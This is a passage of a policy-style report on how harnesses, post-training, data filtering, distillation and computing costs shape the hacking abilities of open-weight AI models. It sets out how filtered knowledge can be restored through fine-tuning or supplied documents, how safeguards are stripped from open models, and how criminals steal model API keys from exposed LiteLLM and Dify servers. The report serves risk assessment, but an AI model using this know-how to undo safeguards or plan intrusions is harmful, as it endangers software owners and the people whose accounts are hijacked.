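METR compared commercial harnesses with its own general-purpose ones on time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete, measured in human working time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a basic loop in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial products, which companies design for use with a person present. No user was present in METR's tests, but GPT-5 in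 Codex ended many runs by offering further help.

Results from the Terminal-Bench command-line tests are similar. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, but tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

Two harnesses can have similar average scores but differ widely on particular kinds of task. Arjmandi compared Anthropic's harness with a neutral one on private tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8, and found that their average scores were only 1.25 points apart. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points worse on repairs to existing code and 23.7 points better on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the finding needs replication.

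The main evidence for large effects comes from Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents. In one of its tests, CORE-Bench, an agent reruns the code from a scientific paper and answers questions about the results. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in Princeton's CORE-Agent harness and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent.

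Some of that gap may have come from the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in CORE-Bench and added new tasks. On the revised version, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. But GPT-5.4 had a larger gap than the original one, scoring 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex. It took 56% of its answers from pictures of charts in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across all the agents, reading a chart worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so the harness was not bad for every model.

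Researchers also disagree about whether the harness or the model matters more. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Princeton data and found that, after allowing for price, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In some cases, changing the harness made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Dan and colleagues attributed 2.7% of the variation to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Most of the Princeton comparisons set a harness built for a particular test against one general-purpose harness, using 18 models of varying ability, whereas Dan and colleagues compared three competent coding harnesses, using three fairly strong models. Together, the analyses suggest that an attacker loses a lot by using an unsuitable harness but gains little by looking for the best of several suitable ones. All of these tests involve ordinary work, and the harness may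 matter more or less for finding software flaws.

### Whether better models need less harness

Fan and colleagues tested three sizes of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3, so their results show how the value of each part of a harness changes with model size. The table gives the gains on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest sizes. The figures for trimming are averages across the four methods they tried.

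| Part added to the harness | Gain, 30 billion parameters | Gain, 550 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan that the model keeps up to date | 12 | −2 |
| Ready-made tools for files and searches, besides bash | 15 | −4 |
| Context trimming, 128,000-token window | 0 | 6 |
| Context trimming, 32,000-token window | 12 | 48 |

Plans and ready-made tools substitute for a better model. With a plan, the share of the small model's runs that ended before it had edited anything fell from 69% to 28%. For the large model, which rarely had this problem, the plan mainly prevented repeated checking, which cut the cost by about 30%.

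Trimming complements model ability. Without it, the large model solved fewer tasks than the small one in the 32,000-token window (6.4% against 9.4%), because most of the large model's runs ended early. Trimming let it use its greater ability. A larger window reduces the need for trimming, but longer tasks fill that window too, and people are likely to give longer tasks to better models.

Removing much of the harness can also have little effect on a strong model's results. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test, removed its command line in another, and used a year-old version of Claude Code in a third. Each time, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard problems.

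GPT-5.4's trouble in CORE-Agent shows that a strong model can still depend on its harness. The Princeton team suspects that newer Claude models are better tuned to Claude Code, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a company can train a model inside its own harness while adjusting the harness to suit the model. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Further training may therefore make a model less dependent on harnesses in general or more dependent on a particular one.

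There is also a theoretical reason to expect some benefit to remain. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a procedure may be unable to represent the whole procedure. In that case, a harness that calls the model once for each step can complete a procedure the model can't complete alone.

### How far the lack of a harness would hold someone back

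A coding harness reads files, edits them and runs commands, which a firm repairing its online shop needs as much as an intruder does. Some integrations have fewer legitimate uses. A web search is useful to almost anyone, but few people have an innocent reason to want to connect a model to a particular hospital's patient records.

Nobody can effectively withhold the basic loop, since mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Codex are all free to download. Private harnesses can also leak, as the code behind Anthropic's Claude Code did by accident in March 2026. Gundlach and colleagues suggest making a harness depend on online services that only legitimate organisations can use, so that a stolen copy is of little use. The owner of a database or account can similarly cut off an integration by cancelling a key that someone is abusing. Neither measure would stop an attacker from using a different harness for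 work that needs no special access.

Other layers can replace much of what a harness does. A more capable model can manage with bash, and more computing power can support a larger context window. A strong model can even write a harness for a weaker one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had several models write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about what people believe and want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, although the model that wrote it had seen only 5% of the questions. Much of the gain came from ordinary code that did the reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini's place on these particular tests, so a model might not do as well at building a harness for open-ended work.

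The choice of harness affects cost more consistently than anything else. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han spent 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the success rate, so a fixed budget would yield about three times as many successes in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 14% more per solved task than the cheapest. Because the gap varies by model, an attacker would have to try several harnesses with the chosen model to know whether switching was worthwhile.

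## Training data and post-training: what can be added to or kept out of the weights

An agent needs its harness every time it runs, but its training data only during training. A developer collects text, writes practice tasks and builds software to grade the results, and training uses all of this to change the weights. Anyone who later obtains the weights gets those changes too.

Data therefore differs from the other complementary assets. Every hospital that bought a scanner still needed someone to service it, but a person who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro would need practice environments like Moonshot's only to train the model further.

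Before release, a developer can choose which abilities to train into the model and which to leave out, but it can't control which harness people use once the weights are public. Leaving material out of the training data reduces misuse only if the ability depends on that material and nobody can easily put it back.

### More ability from the same base model

Z.ai, the Chinese laboratory also known as Zhipu AI, built GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 on the same base model (the model produced by the first large round of training) and changed only the post-training. On CyberGym, where an agent must confirm known flaws in real software by crashing the faulty program, Z.ai's score rose from 48.3% with GLM-5 to 68.7% with GLM-5.1.

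So a large gain in security work does not require a new base model. The cause of the gain is harder to identify, because post-training changes many things at once. Unsloth's *GLM-5.1*, a guide to running the model, mentions a new chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model, which supports a search tool designed for Claude. Z.ai obtained the 68.7% in Claude Code, so a better fit with that harness may explain part of the rise. *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* notes that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some CyberGym tasks, which probably lowered their scores. Part of GLM-5.1's gain may likewise come from refusing less often than GLM-5, rather than from new skill.

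A better harness improved the performance of the same weights by nearly as much. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in a harness where a managing agent divides the work among other agents and a reviewer checks the results. The model scored 84.0%, 15.3 points more than it did in Claude Code.

A later pair of models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, gives clearer evidence about post-training. They share a base model, so Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training in its model card. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai added data on discovering software flaws and expected the model to get better at detecting them, but it also got much better at exploiting them. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and on a timed test it completed 105 tasks in two hours, up from 29. Z.ai had not expected the ability to grow so fast, so a developer can't assume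 that a model will learn only what the added data was meant to teach.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, almost the same as the older GLM-5.1 did in Tencent's harness. The set-ups differed, but this suggests that someone with a good harness and the older weights could already have had much of this ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro without the hacking material

Maier (2026), in the newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased post-training. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between initial training and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. To test the effect of removing this material, Moonshot took out both and kept the general coding tasks.

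*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test that compared the released model with a version trained on unfiltered data. The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%.

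The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.2 points over K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The remaining 47.7 points came from training that was meant to exclude hacking. Some security material may have slipped through the filter, but general practice at coding and long tasks probably produced most of that gain.

The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts per task also hides some of the difference. If attempts were independent, the unfiltered version would have a 54% chance of success per attempt and the released one 43%. A fourth attempt would then use a third more computing and raise the released model's score to 89%, nearly cancelling the filter's effect.

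Real attempts are not independent, so extra tries usually help less than this. For example, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours on the timed test, only 25 more than in two. Even with three times as long, it completed fewer tasks than Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos 5, which completed 181 in the first two hours.

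Other tests confirm that the released model is still very capable. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 95% on a version of CyberGym, compared with 58% for K3, in results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on three simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5's level, though neither model completed the hardest network. These tests can't measure the effect of the filter, because Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version.

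According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot stated a modest aim, that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the filter moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, to below it. By that measure, the release added little risk. But K3.1 Pro leads a version of the DeepSeek model by 64% to 57% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which combines several security tests, so a small cut can change which model leads on one test but not on another.

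### Filtering from the beginning

Moonshot filtered its training data late, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Casper and colleagues review evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first large round of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the data before pretraining. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. An automatic search for suspicious terms flagged less than 10% of the documents. The strictest filter discarded all of these, while a milder one used a small classifier to check some of them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse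 on multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The filtered models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which describes the same research, notes that a few dozen examples can undo such safeguards in minutes.

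The difference probably arises because a safeguard added later suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training exposes it again. An attacker who starts from a model trained on filtered data has to teach it the subject.

An attacker can also supply the missing information without training the model on it. When O'Brien and colleagues put that information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection against this. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. A harness with good search can therefore replace some of what a developer has left out of the weights.

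These models were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the test questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. They tested single answers rather than long projects. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also warn that a dangerous ability might emerge from data that every filter would pass as harmless.

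Filtering has not always worked, even on biology. OpenAI's study of worst-case fine-tuning found that it was ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering works best for whole fields of science and worse for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

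For hacking, they treat the question as open, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills. Moonshot's result is consistent with this worry but doesn't settle it. Its experiment and *Deep Ignorance* differ in subject, model size and when the filtering took place, and any of these could explain why one filter had so much more effect than the other. To find out, a developer would have to leave hacking material out of pretraining, which might damage the model's ordinary programming ability.

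The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, also filtered its training data, leaving out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on some of the missing kind of data and restored part of its predictive ability, though its predictions were still weak. Here too, filtering protects only as long as people who might misuse the model lack the data or the skill to fine-tune the model on it.

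### What someone would need to restore an ability

Fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used for the original training, and so needed a similarly small fraction of the computing power. Choosing suitable text and knowing whether the model's answers are right are harder than getting the computing power. A misuser who could make these judgements reliably would already have much of the missing expertise. Scientists and publishers hold most of the relevant text, and much of it is public, but the owners of sensitive datasets could restrict access to them.

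In hacking, the data is easier to find and the results are easier to check. Software projects publish descriptions of their past flaws and the fixes, and a program can test whether an attack worked. Turning published flaws into good practice tasks still takes work, but models can do some of it. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai had an agent check that each task was solvable and used records of earlier runs to close off ways of cheating. Reinforcement learning on a model the size of K3.1 Pro would also need far more hardware than running it, so an individual would more likely start with a smaller model.

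A filter that stops nearly everyone from restoring an ability could still fail if one capable group succeeds and publishes the new weights for others to download. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards, though most of those changes remove refusals, which takes far fewer resources than teaching a missing subject.

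### Distillation

A developer can also obtain training data from another model. In *distillation*, the developer gives a stronger model many tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can thus benefit indirectly from data and practice environments that its developer never had. In Teece's terms, distillation weakens appropriability even for a closed model, because customers who buy access to its answers can use them to reproduce some of its capability.

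The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The article links the allegation to K3's weakness at hacking. A closed model that refuses to write attacks produces few examples of them, so a model trained on its answers could become good at coding without becoming equally good at exploits. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI did find that K3 was weaker at hacking. In CAISI's simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

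This fits the allegation but is weak evidence for it, since a model could be worse at hacking for many other reasons. If the teacher's refusals did limit K3, the effect lasted no more than three months, by which time K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks after further training that was meant to exclude hacking. A closed developer's refusals may therefore delay the spread of an ability without preventing it.

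Developers also don't need to distill a rival's model to build a strong one. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters, without distilling any outside company's model. It scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Stopping distillation would raise costs for developers who rely on it, but well-funded ones could do without it.

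### Harness procedures that move into the weights

Training can also build part of the harness into the weights. Suppose a harness instructs a model to write a plan, test each change and try again if the test fails. A developer can save the successful runs, delete the instructions from them and train the model on the rest. The model then plans and tests without being told to. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without saved runs, because rewarding only finished tasks makes the habits that help to finish them more common.

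In the ten-step example, retries by the harness raised the 0.7 model's success rate from 2.8% to 38.9%. If the model learned to notice its own failures and retry, it would reach 38.9% in a harness without retries. Someone who then compared the two harnesses would find almost no difference and might conclude that retries had never mattered.

Moonshot's Kimi blog describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Franzen reports results from Artificial Analysis in which K3.1 Pro improved on K3 most in tasks that required it to act over many steps, as one would expect from this kind of training.

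| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 23% | 25% |

Better judgment within each step could also produce such results. Separating the two explanations would require running both models with and without particular parts of a harness, as Fan and colleagues did with models of different sizes.

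Some parts of a harness can't move into the weights, such as the software that opens files and the passwords to outside accounts. Filtering the training data moves work from the weights to the harness, because the model then needs a search tool to provide the knowledge it lacks. A new release can therefore move work in either direction.

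## Computing power for running open models

A developer pays to train a model once, but anyone who runs it needs computing power for every token it reads or writes.

### What a large model demands

The first demand is memory for the weights. Graphics processors work fast only with numbers in their own memory, and one widely used type has 80 GB of it. The minimum number of processors is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 ÷ bytes of memory per processor,

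rounded up. At 8 bits each, one trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, which would fill 12.5 of these processors, so the model needs thirteen. At 4 bits they take up 500 GB and need seven, though such coarse rounding can make a model less accurate.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes in its 4-bit form, would need eighteen GPUs. The weights of gpt-oss-20b take about 10 GB at 4 bits, but OpenAI's published requirement is 16 GB. The extra 6 GB is for working memory, which Mavrin argues is too little for a coding agent.

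An agent needs more memory because the model also has to store the task so far. For each token in its context, the model keeps intermediate results, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A hypothetical model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about 0.25 MB per token. That comes to 31 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens, roughly the minimum Mavrin thinks coding tasks require. Some designs store far less. Tasks that run at the same time can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. Thirteen processors have 1,040 GB between them, so if the trillion-parameter model had a cache like this, they would have room for only one long task alongside the weights.

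The third demand is processing, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of its total, so it needs about 208 billion operations per token instead of the 5.6 trillion it would need if it used them all. It still has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

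Much of the time it takes to run a model is spent reading its weights from memory, and each read can serve many requests at once. A company with thousands of customers can therefore run a model for much less per token than someone who keeps private machines for a single agent.

### Why few users need to own the machines

The eight processors that Solaiman and colleagues priced for DeepSeek v3 cost at least $32,000 each. Thirteen would cost at least $416,000, excluding servers and electricity. In November 2026, AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

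Most users can avoid this expense. Cloud companies rent processors by the hour, so a person with one day's work pays for one day. At an assumed price of $3 an hour each, thirteen processors would cost $936 for 24 hours. A company that hosts open models also handles the setup and charges only for the tokens a customer uses.

Someone who wants to run a model privately can also wait for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models for a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. Its measures include exam questions and people's ratings of chatbot answers. These need much less memory than a long agent task, so the lag may be longer for agents. Still, Mavrin lists four open models of 20 to 31 billion parameters that can code well on a consumer PC. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, has a published score of 72.4% on SWE-bench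 Verified. Another, Devstral Small 2, scored 68% in its developer's harness but 56.4% in the leaderboard's, so a home user may not get the published performance.

### The price of a simulated attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the cost of using models for hacking. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run to attack a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. A $10,000 budget would therefore pay for 117 runs with Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2, or about 8,400 with V4-Pro.

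All of these come to less than a dollar per million tokens, although Moonshot's list price for K3.1 Pro is $2 per million for input alone. They are probably lower because an agent resends its growing record every turn, and providers often give a large discount on text they have recently processed.

Advertised prices may differ from the cost of the computing. AISI ran the open models through other providers and notes that real costs may vary. A developer might also set low prices to win customers, which would not help someone who rents processors and runs the weights independently.

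The model with the lowest cost per run may not have the lowest cost per success. V4-Pro costs about a seventieth as much per run as Opus, so it is cheaper per success if it succeeds more than 1.4% as often. GLM-5.2 has to succeed at least 54% as often as Opus. If a model can't get past a particular step, more attempts add cost without producing a success.

AISI also compared costs on narrower tasks, using only those that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. This excludes any task that only the more expensive model could solve reliably, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of the hardest tasks.

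### Ord's argument that releases matter less

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can improve performance by the same amount as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

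Ord considers what would happen if developers got most of their progress by using more inference per task. Suppose the best performance took a hundred times as much inference per task. The same machines could then do only a hundredth as many tasks. Anyone who downloaded or stole the weights would still face the same running costs as everyone else. Those costs would make up most of the total, so getting the weights for free would save relatively little. Open weights would become less useful and less dangerous. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the original version of the paper, says this would lower the importance of open-weight models. The later version says it would lower their importance "somewhat".

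Ord also makes an important exception for people who need only a few excellent answers, such as information for a chemical or biological weapon, and so don't have to run the model at scale. They can spend more on each task, which makes more models good enough for their purpose. Suppose an attacker has $8,500, enough for a hundred runs at $85 each. If each run needs a hundred times as much inference, the attacker can afford only one. That would ruin a fraud that depends on reaching many victims, but it might not matter to someone with a single target.

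The argument depends on ability coming from inference at the time of use. Developers can also use inference during training, by having a model work on problems at length and then training on the results. Ord finds the consequences of this less clear, but people who download the weights get some of the benefit with them. Ord also assumed that post-training would add relatively little, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro improved greatly through post-training alone. If those models also write more per task than their predecessors, users must supply the computing power for part of the improvement.

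### Falling prices

Even if Ord is right about running costs, they may not stay high for long. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to cancel a hundredfold increase in inference is

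ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

At Epoch AI's rate, this is 1.8 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. Those rates give 3.9 and 1.4 years. The rate varies a lot between tasks. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

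None of these estimates is for hacking, but AISI's prices give a rough idea of how fast its price is falling. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and cost about 2.5 times less on the tasks both could do. At that rate, the price would fall about 15-fold in a year. V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and cost 45 times less. Two pairs of models from different companies can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to think that hacking is getting cheaper more slowly than other work.

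These price falls come partly from new models that do the same work with less computing. The cost of running a model downloaded last year falls more slowly, because only better hardware and better software for running it can reduce that cost. A developer who relies on high running costs to limit misuse is therefore also relying on others not to publish a more efficient model. Ord's argument is stronger for the newest abilities, which may need a great deal of inference at first, than for abilities that are a year or two old.

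### Stolen computing power and model access

Ord also assumes that whoever runs a model pays for it, but criminals can use somebody else's account. The security company Sysdig calls the theft of access to cloud-hosted models "LLMjacking" and describes an underground marketplace that resells the stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills. At AISI's prices, $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 of the long runs with Opus.

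Amazon's threat researchers found criminals using AI agents to steal the model access those agents need. The criminals were running ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for testing a company's defences. ARTEX has no model of its own and must connect to an outside one, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). CJ Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that the company's network of decoy computers captured requests from ARTEX agents from 3 October to 5 November 2026. The requests contained the agents' working memory from attacks in progress.

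Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the agents were looking for keys to model providers in applications left open to the internet. One of these, LiteLLM, connects software to many different models, so a single installation may store several keys. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Pirater pour survivre* that the attackers then used the stolen keys to run their own agents. Sabin (2026) adds in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that attackers can use this access to find more credentials, and so expand without paying for computing. Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, which reveal the attackers' methods well but not how much access they obtained from real victims.

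In other cases, thieves quickly put stolen access to use. In October 2026, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that contained malware. About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes to AI models through a hijacked account.

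Most of these thefts involve access to models that someone else hosts, often closed ones. A thief with such access may not need open weights, which reduces the marginal risk of releasing them. But the provider's safeguards still apply, and the victim can cancel the key after noticing the bill. In another case, Sysdig found an intruder who used the victim's hosted models and also started graphics processors on the victim's account to train a model. Someone could run an open-weight model on such machines without paying for them or sending prompts to a model provider, so the provider's checks on what a model writes would not apply.

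Price still matters to attackers, even with theft as an option. The FBI reports that attackers' ARTEX installations most often use DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because of their relatively low cost. Cost would hardly matter if every attacker had plenty of free access.

### How far a lack of computing power would hold someone back

Computing power is general-purpose. The processors that run a coding agent for an online shop can also run an attack, so no one can tell from an order for thirteen of them what the buyer intends to do.

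Cloud and hosting companies can refuse suspicious customers, but nobody can easily take back a machine that someone already owns. Withholding computing power would therefore do more to limit the use of large open models, which few people can run at home, than of models that fit on a consumer graphics card.

People can also manage with less computing power of their own. A smaller model may be good enough, and a better harness can reduce the number of attempts, as in the ten-step example. A person can also use a stolen key to access a closed model, which runs on the provider's computers.

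Cost depends above all on the number of attacks. One long run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, which would deter almost nobody. A thousand runs would cost $46,000, or $1,190 with V4-Pro if the weaker model were good enough. An attacker with private machines could run them one after another on the same thirteen processors, but that might take too long. Running them all at once on the hypothetical model with a 31 GB cache would require nearly 400 more processors for the caches alone, which would cost over $12 million at $32,000 each. Few criminals could buy that much hardware, so most would have to rent it, spread the work across hosting accounts or steal access. The hijacked account in CrowdStrike's case handled more than 1,600 requests a second, so theft can supply capacity on that scale, at least until someone detects it.

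## Experiments on finding software flaws that vary the model and the harness

In tests of ordinary programming, replacing one suitable harness with another had little effect. Breaking into software involves different tasks: finding a flaw in a large body of code, confirming that it is real, writing an *exploit* (a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent) and often moving on to other computers on the same network. During 2026, several security companies argued that the harness matters most in this work, while Anthropic and government institutes published results in which better models made a large difference. Much of the disagreement arises because they tested different stages of an attack.

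### Separating the model from the harness

The best experiment would run several models in several harnesses on the same software, repeating each combination many times. Testing many models in one harness, or one model in many harnesses, can't show whether a better harness helps some models more than others. The experiment would also include code without flaws, to count false alarms, and use flaws that became public after the models were trained.

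In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini came fairly close to this design for two models. They work at Hacktron, which sells automated security testing. They tested the models on Fider, an open-source web application for collecting customer feedback, whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws. The agents received the code from before the fixes, could read it and write test scripts, and had no internet access. Eight models ran in Hacktron's harness, which takes a model through a fixed series of tasks to find flaws and then validate them. GPT-5.5 also ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 also ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

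| Model | Score in its developer's harness | Score in Hacktron's harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% | 3 |

These scores give severe flaws more weight. By a plain count, GPT-5.5 went from finding seven flaws to finding eleven, including two more critical ones, and Opus 4.8 went from five to six.

Switching from Opus 4.8 in Claude Code to GPT-5.5 in Hacktron's harness raises the score by 46 points. Changing the model first adds 6 points, and changing the harness then adds 40. Changing the harness first adds 3 points, and changing the model then adds 43. The model therefore accounts for 13% or 93% of the gain, depending on the order, much as in the ten-step example.

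The figures are rough. Codex and Claude Code are different products, so the table's middle column mixes two harnesses. Hacktron reports only one result for each combination, and a difference of one flaw could easily be chance. When Liu and Han repeated coding runs unchanged, 13% of the outcomes on hard tasks changed, which would be about two flaws in fifteen. The answer key contains only flaws that two rival companies' AI tools had already reported, so an agent got no credit for finding others, and the published scores don't count false alarms. Pedhapati and colleagues don't know why Opus 4.8 did so badly, but they suspect that its safeguards interfered or that it found real flaws and then dismissed them.

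Hacktron's own results also show how much the model matters. In the same harness, the eight models scored between 20% and 89%. DeepSeek V4, the best open model, scored 69%, higher than GPT-5.5 in Codex. But every open model missed the same one of the three critical flaws, which only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found. Pedhapati and colleagues, who sell a harness, accept that some flaws are beyond a given model whatever harness it uses.

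*Mythos vs harness*, by the security company Aikido, reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran Claude Opus 4.6 in different harnesses on the same tasks, and that the model passed four times as many tests in the best harness as in the worst. Aikido contrasts this with a gap of about one percentage point between leading models on standard coding tests. However, this comparison includes bad harnesses but only the best models. The gap between models would probably have been larger if one of them had been much weaker.

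Working security teams usually improve the model and the harness at the same time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a sudden improvement in AI-written reports of flaws to much more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Both changed within a few months, so Mozilla's experience doesn't show which contributed more.

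### Detecting a flaw

This argument centres on Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders and reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

Within two days, Stanislav Fort had tested much cheaper models on some of the same flaws, as he reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws. He extracted the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, explained where the function's input came from, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess its security. The models had no tools and gave one answer each. All eight detected the flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11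 per million tokens.

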